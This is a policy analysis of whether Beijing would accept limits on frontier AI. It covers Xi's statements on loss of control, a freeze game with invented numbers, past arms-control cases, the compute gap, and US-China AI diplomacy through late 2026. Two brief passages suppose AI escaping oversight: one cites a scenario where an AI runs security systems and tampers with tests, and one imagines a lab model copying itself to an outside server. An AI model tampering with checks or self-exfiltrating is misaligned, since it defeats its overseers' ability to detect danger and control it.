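On 8 July 2026, nine days before his Shanghai speech, Xi addressed a domestic audience of China's leading scientists. Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement* translates the main points. Xi said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other technologies was becoming more apparent, and Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". But safety and ethics came last of his six points, and he didn't mention loss of control there. He did ask for more Chinese influence over international rules. In Shanghai, speaking to an international audience, he put safety second of four points and mentioned loss of control.

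The difference between the two speeches suggests that diplomacy explains some of Xi's language, though probably not all of it. Arcesati writes that Xi had already warned about loss of control in January 2026, at a Politburo session on future industries. The official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, refers only generally to guarding against "related risks". If Arcesati is right, Xi was more worried in private than the public summary showed. We would expect the reverse if his warnings were purely diplomatic.

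A Party study guide from 2024 also suggests real concern. It explained that year's main policy decision to officials, and told them to give up unrestrained growth at the expense of safety and to regulate AI before harm occurred. That advice is in tension with the trigger-based approach in the Five-Year Plan. The leadership may have changed its mind, or different drafters may have prevailed each time.

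By these tests, the Party's fears of uncontrolled information and of falling behind are well documented, because it has written binding rules on information and put enormous sums into keeping up. The evidence that it fears misuse is thinner but includes some proposed bans. The evidence that it fears losing control of AI consists almost entirely of statements, though in two years these have gone from being made by technical committees to being made by Xi himself.

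### The distance from the scenarios

A government can adopt the remedies on record, such as monitoring, early warning and emergency switches, without slowing down. They all depend on somebody noticing the danger in time and on the switch working. Neither happens in *AI 2027*, because the AI runs the security systems and has probably tampered with the tests. A leader who trusts the switch has no need for a treaty, and would want a cap on capability only if he believed that the usual precautions might fail without anyone knowing.

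The argument for slowing down appears in Chinese state media. In February 2026 China Daily published *Superintelligence development*, an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline. Zeng, a researcher, thinks safety should come first. The editors added that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed", but concluded that oversight should become more precise and effective.

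His position could harden quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, and few governments are as sensitive to rival centres of power as China's. A serious accident in a Chinese laboratory might persuade the leadership of the danger faster than years of warnings from people in California.

Even if China's leaders feared losing control of AI, their first response would probably be domestic, because the Party can order Chinese companies to test a model or shut it down without any agreement with Washington. They would have a reason to seek shared limits only if they also believed that an out-of-control American system could endanger China. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute that belief to Beijing, and the MIRI drafts depend on it, but Xi hasn't expressed it in his published speeches.

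## Does being behind make a state more willing to accept limits?

Being behind makes a state more willing to accept limits mainly when it doesn't expect to catch up. *AI 2027* infers from China's shortage of chips that Beijing would want a treaty, because a state that is losing a race gains from stopping it. But a freeze would also keep that state in second place, and it might prefer to keep racing. In four well-known cases between 1922 and 2019, the state that was behind accepted limits once and refused them three times.

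### The arguments for and against a freeze

A government that expects to lose is better off with a freeze, which leaves it in second place rather than defeated. The leader also gives up more progress in a freeze because it was moving faster. If the trailing state is poorer, a freeze saves it money it could hardly afford to spend.

On the other hand, a freeze could make a trailing state's temporary weakness permanent, because the leader keeps whatever advantage it had at signing. The leader may also cheat, and with more chips and better models it could do more in secret than the trailing state could. If the trailing state expects better chips in three years, or a breakthrough that makes chips matter less, signing means giving up its chance to catch up.

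The usual model of an AI race treats the two countries as identical, so it can't show how being behind changes a country's choice. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who favour racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the other country does, so both race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this conclusion, partly because racing makes catastrophes more likely and some of these would harm the winner too. To include the effect of being behind, a model would have to make the value of racing depend on a country's chance of winning.

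### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the trailing state values winning the race at 100, losing at −100, and being frozen in second place at −20. If the leader signs a freeze and then cheats, the trailing state loses and gets −100.

If the trailing state thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−100) = −60, while a freeze the leader honours is worth −20. If the leader cheats with probability *c*, the freeze is worth −20 × (1 − *c*) − 100 × *c*, or −20 − 80*c*. That is better than −60 as long as *c* is below 50 per cent, so the trailing state would sign even if it thought the leader had a 40 per cent chance of cheating.

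If the same state thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0. It would then reject any freeze, because even one that everyone honours is worth −20.

| Chance of winning | Value of racing | A freeze is better if the chance of cheating is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −80 | below 75% |
| 20% | −60 | below 50% |
| 30% | −40 | below 25% |
| 40% | −20 | never (a fully honest freeze only ties) |
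| 50% | 0 | never |

The size of the gap affects these calculations only through what the trailing government believes about its chances in the race, the leader's honesty and what coming second would be like. Two advisers could agree on how many chips each country has and still give opposite advice if one thinks chips will decide the race and the other expects better software to make up the difference.

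The −20 for second place is also a belief, and leaders who thought that coming second would leave their government at a rival's mercy might put it at −70. Then even the state with a 20 per cent chance would race. An agreement that gave the trailing state time to catch up, as the one in *AI 2040* does, would make second place less bad.

A danger that threatens both sides changes the result more than anything else. Go back to the state with an even chance of winning, and suppose that racing might end in a shared disaster worth −200, such as loss of control, while an honest freeze would prevent it. If the disaster has probability *d*, racing is now worth (1 − *d*) × 0 − 200*d*, or −200*d*. A fully trusted freeze becomes better once *d* exceeds 10 per cent. If there is also a 25 per cent chance that the leader will cheat, the freeze is worth −40 and the disaster's probability has to exceed 20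 per cent. (It has to be slightly higher still if the leader's secret project could cause the disaster too.)

### Why the leader might refuse

The same numbers help explain why Washington turns Beijing down in *AI 2027*. If one side's gain is the other's loss, a freeze worth −20 to the trailing state is worth 20 to the leader. But a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning values racing at 60, so it refuses. Concessions don't help, because the trailing state gains 40 from the freeze and the leader loses 40, so compensating the leader would use up the trailing state's entire gain.

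The risk of a shared disaster can make both states willing to accept a freeze, but the leader is harder to persuade. With the disaster included, the leader values racing at 60 − 260*d*, and prefers a freeze only when *d*, the probability of disaster, is above about 15 per cent. The trailing state with a 20 per cent chance of winning would have signed even without that risk. So when both governments agree that one of them is clearly losing, fear of losing is enough to make that government accept a freeze, but the leader has to fear the technology itself. A trailing government that thinks the race is close would also have to fear the technology before it accepted.

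Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could dominate everyone else completely. This weakens the case for racing, but also the trailing state's case for a freeze. If winning is worth only 40 and losing −40, a state with a 20 per cent chance of winning values racing at −24. A freeze valued at −20 is only slightly better, and that advantage disappears if the chance of cheating reaches 20 per cent. A Chinese government that sees AI as something like electricity, as Xi's comparisons suggest, could be well behind and still see little reason to make concessions for a treaty.

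### Moscow and the Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had only about nine. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines. The authority would have inspectors, and no country could use its UN veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs, but only in stages, once the controls were working.

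Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He wanted to ban the bomb first, destroy existing weapons within three months of the ban taking effect, and set up controls afterwards. In later speeches Soviet diplomats objected that the United States would keep its monopoly while everyone else opened their mines and laboratories. They also said that the Soviet Union would always be outvoted in the authority, which would interfere in its economy, and that ending the veto would undermine the UN Charter. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

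The Soviet government also expected to catch up. Stalin had put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme in August 1945. In October 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned the UN that one side might answer the other's atomic bombs with its own. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. Freezing the race in 1946 would have left Moscow without a bomb or any experience of building one, relying on an American promise to disarm.

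### Japan and the naval ratios, 1922

At the Washington naval conference, Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than the United States or Britain. The treaty of February 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, which gave Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent, the least they thought they needed to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific.

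Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, explained his reasons in a message to Tokyo in December 1921. He wrote that Japan couldn't fight a war without money, and that only the United States, its most likely enemy, could lend it enough. The navy already took nearly a third of the national budget. If the building race continued, America's larger industry would leave Japan further behind than the treaty did.

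In return, the United States agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain accepted a similar restriction on Hong Kong, which would make it harder for either to fight near Japan. The Americans also offered to scrap 30 of their battleships and battlecruisers, many of them unfinished. Cheating was difficult because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can watch. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that Japan would settle for 60 per cent, so the Americans had no need to offer more.

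Katō's chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji (no relation), had argued for 70 per cent and saw the lower ratio as a humiliation. Officers who shared his view later gained control of the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and then demanded equality. Japan's leaders had accepted the limits in 1922 because of the gap, but the officers who later controlled the navy did not think the gap justified them.

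### China and the test ban, 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in Moscow in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. China had no bomb yet, and its government had denounced the treaty as a "big fraud" several days before the signing.

Beijing said the three powers were using the treaty to protect their nuclear monopoly. They had already carried out hundreds of tests and could continue underground, while the treaty would restrict countries without the bomb. It also did not stop the United States from making, storing or using nuclear weapons. China called instead for a world conference to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons.

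China was also close to building a bomb. It tested its first one in the atmosphere in October 1964, fourteen months after the signing, and didn't manage an underground test until 1969. A promise to test only underground would therefore have hindered China much more than it hindered the three signatories. China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, when it already had an arsenal.

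### China and three-way nuclear talks, from 2019

In 2019 the first Trump administration began pressing China to join the United States and Russia in a nuclear arms agreement. That May the foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said China would not join three-way negotiations. He and other officials said China kept its forces at the minimum its security required, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. In July 2020 Fu Cong, the ministry's head of arms control, said China would happily join "the next day" if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew it wouldn't.

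The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2020 that China had about 320 nuclear warheads and the United States 5,800. Beijing cited the gap as its reason for staying out of arms control talks, although the simple version of the bargaining argument implies that a country so far behind should welcome a ceiling on its rivals. An agreement that froze the numbers of 2019 would also have prevented China from expanding its arsenal to the 600 or more warheads that the institute estimated it had by 2025. Beijing refused again in August 2025, calling the request neither reasonable nor realistic.

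### What four cases can show

The way the gap was changing fits these decisions better than its size. Japan expected to fall further behind and accepted limits. The Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1963 refused them while working on bombs that would soon greatly reduce their disadvantage. China in 2019 was far behind but had the money to expand its arsenal. Trust also varied, since Japan could check on other countries' battleships more easily than the Soviet Union could check on American laboratories.

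But four cases can't establish a rule, and these aren't a random sample. All are famous, three concern nuclear weapons, and two involve the same country. They also leave out proposals that the leading state never made because it expected a refusal or preferred to race. Different cases would give a different score. For instance, the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, and many historians think it did so partly because it feared that American technology would outclass its own.

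Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in how much a country gains by closing part of the gap. A few dozen bombs that can survive an attack will deter a rival with thousands, so China could stop well short of equality and still be fairly safe. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, a country that closes most of the gap could still lose everything. That would make a freeze more attractive to a trailing state than it was in the nuclear cases, but only if its leaders believed superintelligence would give such an advantage.

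A trailing state should find a temporary freeze easier to accept than a permanent one, because it could use the time to improve its position. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends freezing AI development for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide when it could safely resume. Of the eight agreements Finke examined, including the Washington treaty, none set out conditions for ending the agreement altogether. Finke also expects governments' incentives to depend on the gap between the leader and the next country, which Finke takes to be about seven months.

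### How far behind is China?

China's average lag is also seven months in Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one measure of capability. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have reached the same level between four and fourteen months later. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. In November, the China analyst Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American lead was six to nine months.

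Other measures make the gap look much smaller. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the gap between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) reported that the leading American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record.

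These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a 3 per cent difference can still take months to close if the best models score within a few points of one another. Stanford HAI also warns that some of the tests are becoming unreliable as models become too capable for them. The gap varies by task. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3, Moonshot's new model, "significantly below" the latest frontier models at hacking, although it had just made news by winning a benchmark.

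All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and the companies may have better ones they haven't released. A Chinese company that learns from the outputs of American models may also find it easier to stay six months behind than to overtake them.

The compute gap is wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Yam News, a Taiwanese news site, reported from the same research that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak.

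Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Across that range, China's total compute runs from about a fifth below the median estimate to nearly half above it. The estimate excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI described as generally legal at the time. Washington closed that loophole in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of American technology controls published in December.

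Forecasts of the compute gap differ even more than estimates of its present size. Rhodium Group, a research firm, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington lets Chinese customers rent American compute through large American cloud companies, the gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make. If Washington enforces strict controls, the gap reaches 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it could be as wide as 17 to 1 or as narrow as 5 to 1, again depending on Chinese chip production.

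Epoch AI expects memory supply to become less of a bottleneck for Chinese chip production, while computing power per gigabyte of memory becomes more of one. It forecasts that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte will grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Huawei hopes to recover by stacking its circuits vertically, but the first AI chip built that way isn't due until 2030.

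### What this does to Beijing's incentives

Chinese leaders who judge the race mainly by models could think it is close, and by the illustration's logic they would refuse a freeze unless they feared a shared disaster. Those who look at compute could conclude that they are losing badly and should settle. Both views have support within China. China Daily reports that the gap is at a record low. But eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Chinese technology executives were playing down the country's prospects of catching up. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that month that a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.

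Lin's estimate matches the pessimistic case in the illustration, but Lin doesn't set policy. Beijing's actions look more like those of a government that expects to recover. It has pressed companies to do without some of the American chips they could buy, accepting a slower industry now for self-reliance later. Rhodium Group expects it to continue this policy even as the stakes rise. The policy makes sense if the leadership expects a contest lasting decades, but is hard to explain if it thinks the next two years will decide the race.

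China could also still merge its AI developers into a single national project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why *AI 2027* forecast that China would be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's compute. The forecast depended on how much compute one project could use, and it assumed that China would put two-thirds of its share into a single national effort. No merger has happened, so China's strongest developers have less compute than the scenario assumed. But a leader who believes he could still order one may rate his chances higher than the present gap suggests, and be slower to accept a freeze.

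American analysts disagree about whether the gap makes a joint slowdown necessary. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others who fear runaway AI self-improvement think the United States can slow down only if China does too, and they want tighter controls to ensure that it does. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States could slow down alone. He estimates that it has nine times as much compute as China and argues that this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. He estimates that the United States could spend twice as much compute on research as China, increase its lead, and use the rest of its compute for safety, security and running existing models.

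Parrack wrote this to reassure Washington, but it could worry Beijing. If the United States can slow down and still widen its lead, a Chinese leader gains little from an American slowdown, and joining one could leave China further behind. China would gain more from a common ceiling that both countries eventually reached than from a rule that slowed both by the same proportion.

Export controls could make Beijing more or less willing to accept limits. In the illustration, controls that cut China's chance of winning from 40 to 20 per cent would move it from firmly refusing a deal to being willing to sign one, even with a rival that might well cheat. Anthropic similarly argues that a large American lead would help safety talks. But if the same controls persuaded Beijing that Washington meant to keep China behind permanently, Beijing would expect more cheating and value second place less, and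 either change could cancel the effect. Looser controls would make China more hopeful of winning. Selling it three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in a single year would provide more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to an article published by CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations) that argues against such sales.

Instead of racing or accepting a freeze, a trailing China could move against Taiwan to try to cut off America's chip supply, as it does in some of the scenarios. Epoch AI's figures suggest this would be a poor choice, since China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supplies as America's.

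Chinese leaders can follow the compute gap in trade figures and satellite images, but they have much less evidence about the chance of a shared disaster, so their estimate of that chance could change quickly. In September 2026, Beijing dismissed American calls to slow down. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks this response probably reflected geopolitics more than a permanent position, and could change if Chinese companies began to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, China could become more willing to accept limits without falling any further behind.

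## Which AI limits has Beijing accepted or refused so far?

Beijing has accepted some rules on how armies use AI, and it has agreed to set up a channel with Washington for reporting AI incidents. It has not accepted any cap on AI capability, the pace of development or computing power. But no government has publicly offered it one, so as of early December 2026 its position on these heavier limits is better described as untested than as a refusal.

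### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In April 2018 China said it wanted a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. No other permanent member of the Security Council supported a ban, so this looked like a large concession.

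China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons was more limited than it appeared. It covered using the weapons but not developing or making them, and China's position paper defined them very narrowly. A weapon had to be lethal, work without human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn from its surroundings in ways people didn't expect. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside the definition.

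In a 2022 paper, China's delegation kept these five features and called for a ban on "unacceptable" systems that had them. "Acceptable" systems could be highly autonomous as long as people stayed in control. When the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2023, 152 countries supported the resolution and China abstained. It abstained again a year later, when 166 voted in favour. These resolutions called only for a report and more consultations, so a vote in favour would not have restricted any weapons.

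Beijing has also used language that sounds like a limit on the race itself. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged governments, especially those of the major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through the technology. But the paper included no way to measure such an advantage or to check whether anyone was seeking it.

### Military summits and the nuclear pledge

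In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI, where China joined the United States and about 60 other countries in endorsing a general call to action. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed blueprint, which 61 countries endorsed but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them. China had therefore become less willing to sign as the texts became more specific, but by 2026 the United States had also become less willing.

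One item in the Seoul blueprint was human control over every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months after declining to endorse the blueprint, Xi accepted a narrower version of this item from President Biden. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima wording does not cover the early-warning systems and intelligence analysis that inform the decision, which could still rely on AI.

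The Lima pledge is still the firmest limit on AI that China and the United States share, because both governments published it in nearly the same words. It carries no penalty and required Beijing to give up little. But agreeing to it was a change for Beijing, which had refused to discuss its nuclear forces in three-way arms talks.

### Safety summits

China has been more willing to sign general statements about civilian AI. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to always remain under human control. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain, along with the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In February 2025 China signed the Paris AI summit statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

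Of these meetings, the one in Seoul in May 2024 came closest to a cap on capability. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks unless its makers took precautions. Chinese officials took part but didn't sign. One Chinese company, Zhipu, went further and joined 15 other developers in promising not to build or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they set themselves. That promise was voluntary and didn't commit the Chinese government.

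### A slowdown and tighter chip controls in one essay

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down in making their models more capable. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. In the same essay Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

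Beijing replied two days later. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development". The commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Global Times, a Party newspaper, gathered three researchers to argue that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once.

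The commerce ministry, which is responsible for export controls, was clearly rejecting the half about chips. "Hegemony" is its usual complaint about those controls, and a company that slows its own research isn't pursuing hegemony. It is less clear which half Guo was rejecting. "Confrontation" and "vicious competition" fit the chip controls, but "fear-mongering" seems aimed at the reasons for slowing down. If Beijing thinks the danger is exaggerated, better terms on chips might not be enough to win its agreement. Neither ministry said whether China would slow down if the United States did.

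Chinese officials had a simple reason to attack Amodei's motives without accepting or rejecting his proposed slowdown. He was asking American companies to slow down first and hoped to bring China in later. Officials who welcomed that plan would have been endorsing a text in which he also asked Washington to weaken China's industry, and rejecting it outright would have meant telling American companies to keep racing.

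But some opposition in China doesn't depend on chips. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee but doesn't speak for the government, rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "development is paramount".

### What a reply to a company can show

Anthropic couldn't have made a deal with China even if Beijing had liked the essay. It doesn't control American export policy, it can't make its competitors slow down, and it sells models that compete with Chinese ones. It also offered no terms that Beijing could accept. Governments often denounce an idea in public while their diplomats discuss it in private, and they risk almost nothing by denouncing a foreign company.

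The reply is only weak evidence that Beijing would refuse a fair slowdown offered by the US government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before September an analyst saw a 30 per cent chance that Beijing would accept such an offer. If Beijing were willing to accept, there might still have been an 80 per cent chance that it would attack this essay, because of the chip controls. If it were unwilling, that chance might have been 95 per cent. After seeing the attack, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 27 per cent.

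If Beijing refused a formal American offer that bound both countries equally and included no new chip controls, that would be much stronger evidence that it is unwilling to accept limits. If a willing Beijing would refuse such an offer 20 per cent of the time, perhaps as a bargaining tactic, and an unwilling one 90 per cent of the time, then after a refusal the estimated probability of willingness should fall to about 9 per cent.

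The September replies do support the narrower prediction that Beijing would almost certainly refuse Amodei's package of a slowdown and tighter controls if Washington offered it. The objection was to the terms, which would be no more attractive coming from a president.

Events later that month also showed that Beijing's response depends on who makes the proposal. On 23 September Amodei asked the UN Security Council for, among other things, a global system of alerts about AI incidents. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already proposed something similar to China that week. Beijing accepted Bessent's version within days, less than two weeks after it had condemned Amodei's essay. Beijing can therefore denounce an American company's plans for AI and make an AI agreement with the American government in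 the same month. But an alert channel is a much smaller commitment than a slowdown, so the agreement doesn't show that Beijing would accept a slowdown if Bessent proposed one.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). AI came up again in trade talks on 20 September, when Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative in New York. The Chinese account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. Four days later the commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but it was only the first under Trump, since the two countries had already held one in Geneva in May 2024.

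Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) presented this as a sign that Xi was somewhat open to setting boundaries.

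China's diplomats had been calling for international rules for years, so Trump was wrong to say that China wanted no guardrails. But Xi's phrase repeated the language of his 2023 initiative, so it wasn't a new offer, and it didn't commit either country to restrict anything.

According to Xinhua's fuller Chinese readout of the talks, Xi said that the two countries should each develop their strengths "instead of guarding against each other", a reference to American restrictions. He also said they could continue their dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and work together to prevent misuse. The emphasis on misuse suits Beijing because stopping criminals from using AI doesn't require either country to hold back its best models.

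### One agreement in two vocabularies

Both governments published the results of the Washington summit on 25 and 26 September. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The article describes the Chinese statement as one page long and short on detail.

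The two versions used different names for AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing continued to write "artificial intelligence", though both terms referred to AI in general.

A larger gap in the agreement is the definition of an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would trigger the channel or what each side would have to report. Bessent had proposed covering incidents related to national security. Those would include an AI-run cyberattack on a power grid, but might not include a model in a Shanghai laboratory that copied itself to an outside server and was caught an hour later. Washington would learn more from the second case about the danger of losing control of AI, but a Chinese company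 would have more reason to hide it.

Beijing has also left such channels unused when relations were bad. In August 2022, China suspended several military talks when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. It could stop answering an AI channel for similar reasons, perhaps during the kind of crisis in which an unexplained cyberattack would be most dangerous.

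Washington's commitment was doubtful too. On 29 September, three days after both statements were out, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. In *AI 2027*, Chinese diplomats ask for a treaty and Washington turns them down. In reality, Washington has been about as reluctant, but Beijing hasn't publicly asked for more than talks and general rules.

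### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

On 10 November, Bessent said the next summit would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would have gone further than any earlier AI agreement between the two governments, but it wouldn't have stopped either side from releasing a model that failed the tests.

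Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions again. Reports soon said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an interview Trump gave to NBC. Trump said he and Xi both thought some minimum would be good but hadn't discussed what it meant, so the phrase is his description of a conversation, not the name of an agreement. The same day he said he wouldn't allow strong regulation of AI.

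Bessent described something more definite to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the understanding:

- humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

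The three versions differ in what they allow. A ship's defences that fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly, would break the first version but probably not the other two. A swarm of drones that picked its own targets after a general had ordered the attack would comply with the third, since a human launched the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved without necessarily being in control. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

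Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting mentions AI twice. In one sentence, Xi calls on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump also suggests cooperating on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The readout doesn't mention guardrails, a rule on military decisions, the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

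So far, the evidence that China accepted a wider military rule comes from Bessent alone, who was listing the trip's achievements. Beijing published the nuclear pledge itself after Lima, but it hasn't done the same for the Shenzhen understanding. That omission doesn't prove that Bessent invented the understanding, because Chinese readouts are selective and the army may have objected to publishing a promise about its weapons before anyone had defined the terms.

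### Has the dialogue met?

The two governments had said the dialogue would meet in November, but there is no public record that it did. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, wrote on 3 December that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Kanchwala also wrote, citing the *South China Morning Post*, that Bessent and He Lifeng didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. They had an opportunity, since both men had travelled there and He Lifeng sat in on the presidents' talks. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two presidents may have considered their own conversation enough for now.

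A dialogue that lapsed after one meeting would have a precedent, since the Geneva talks never had a second round under Biden. The Chinese delegation also used the Geneva meeting to protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry, and those restrictions are tighter now.

Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss AI in mid-December, when they are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects the trade truce and tariff cuts to be left for that meeting, but doesn't list AI among the unfinished business. If they do return to AI, the first thing to look for is a Chinese text that names the officials running the incident channel or defines an incident, since either would be better evidence of Beijing's intentions than another sentence about human control.

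### The record by kind of limit

All of Beijing's agreements so far concern how people use AI or how governments discuss it. The table lists these agreements separately from Beijing's statements and from rules now in force.

| Kind of limit | What Beijing has said | What it has signed or agreed to | What is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on use: nuclear weapons | Humans should control the decision to use them | The pledge with Biden, November 2024 | A political promise that nobody checks |
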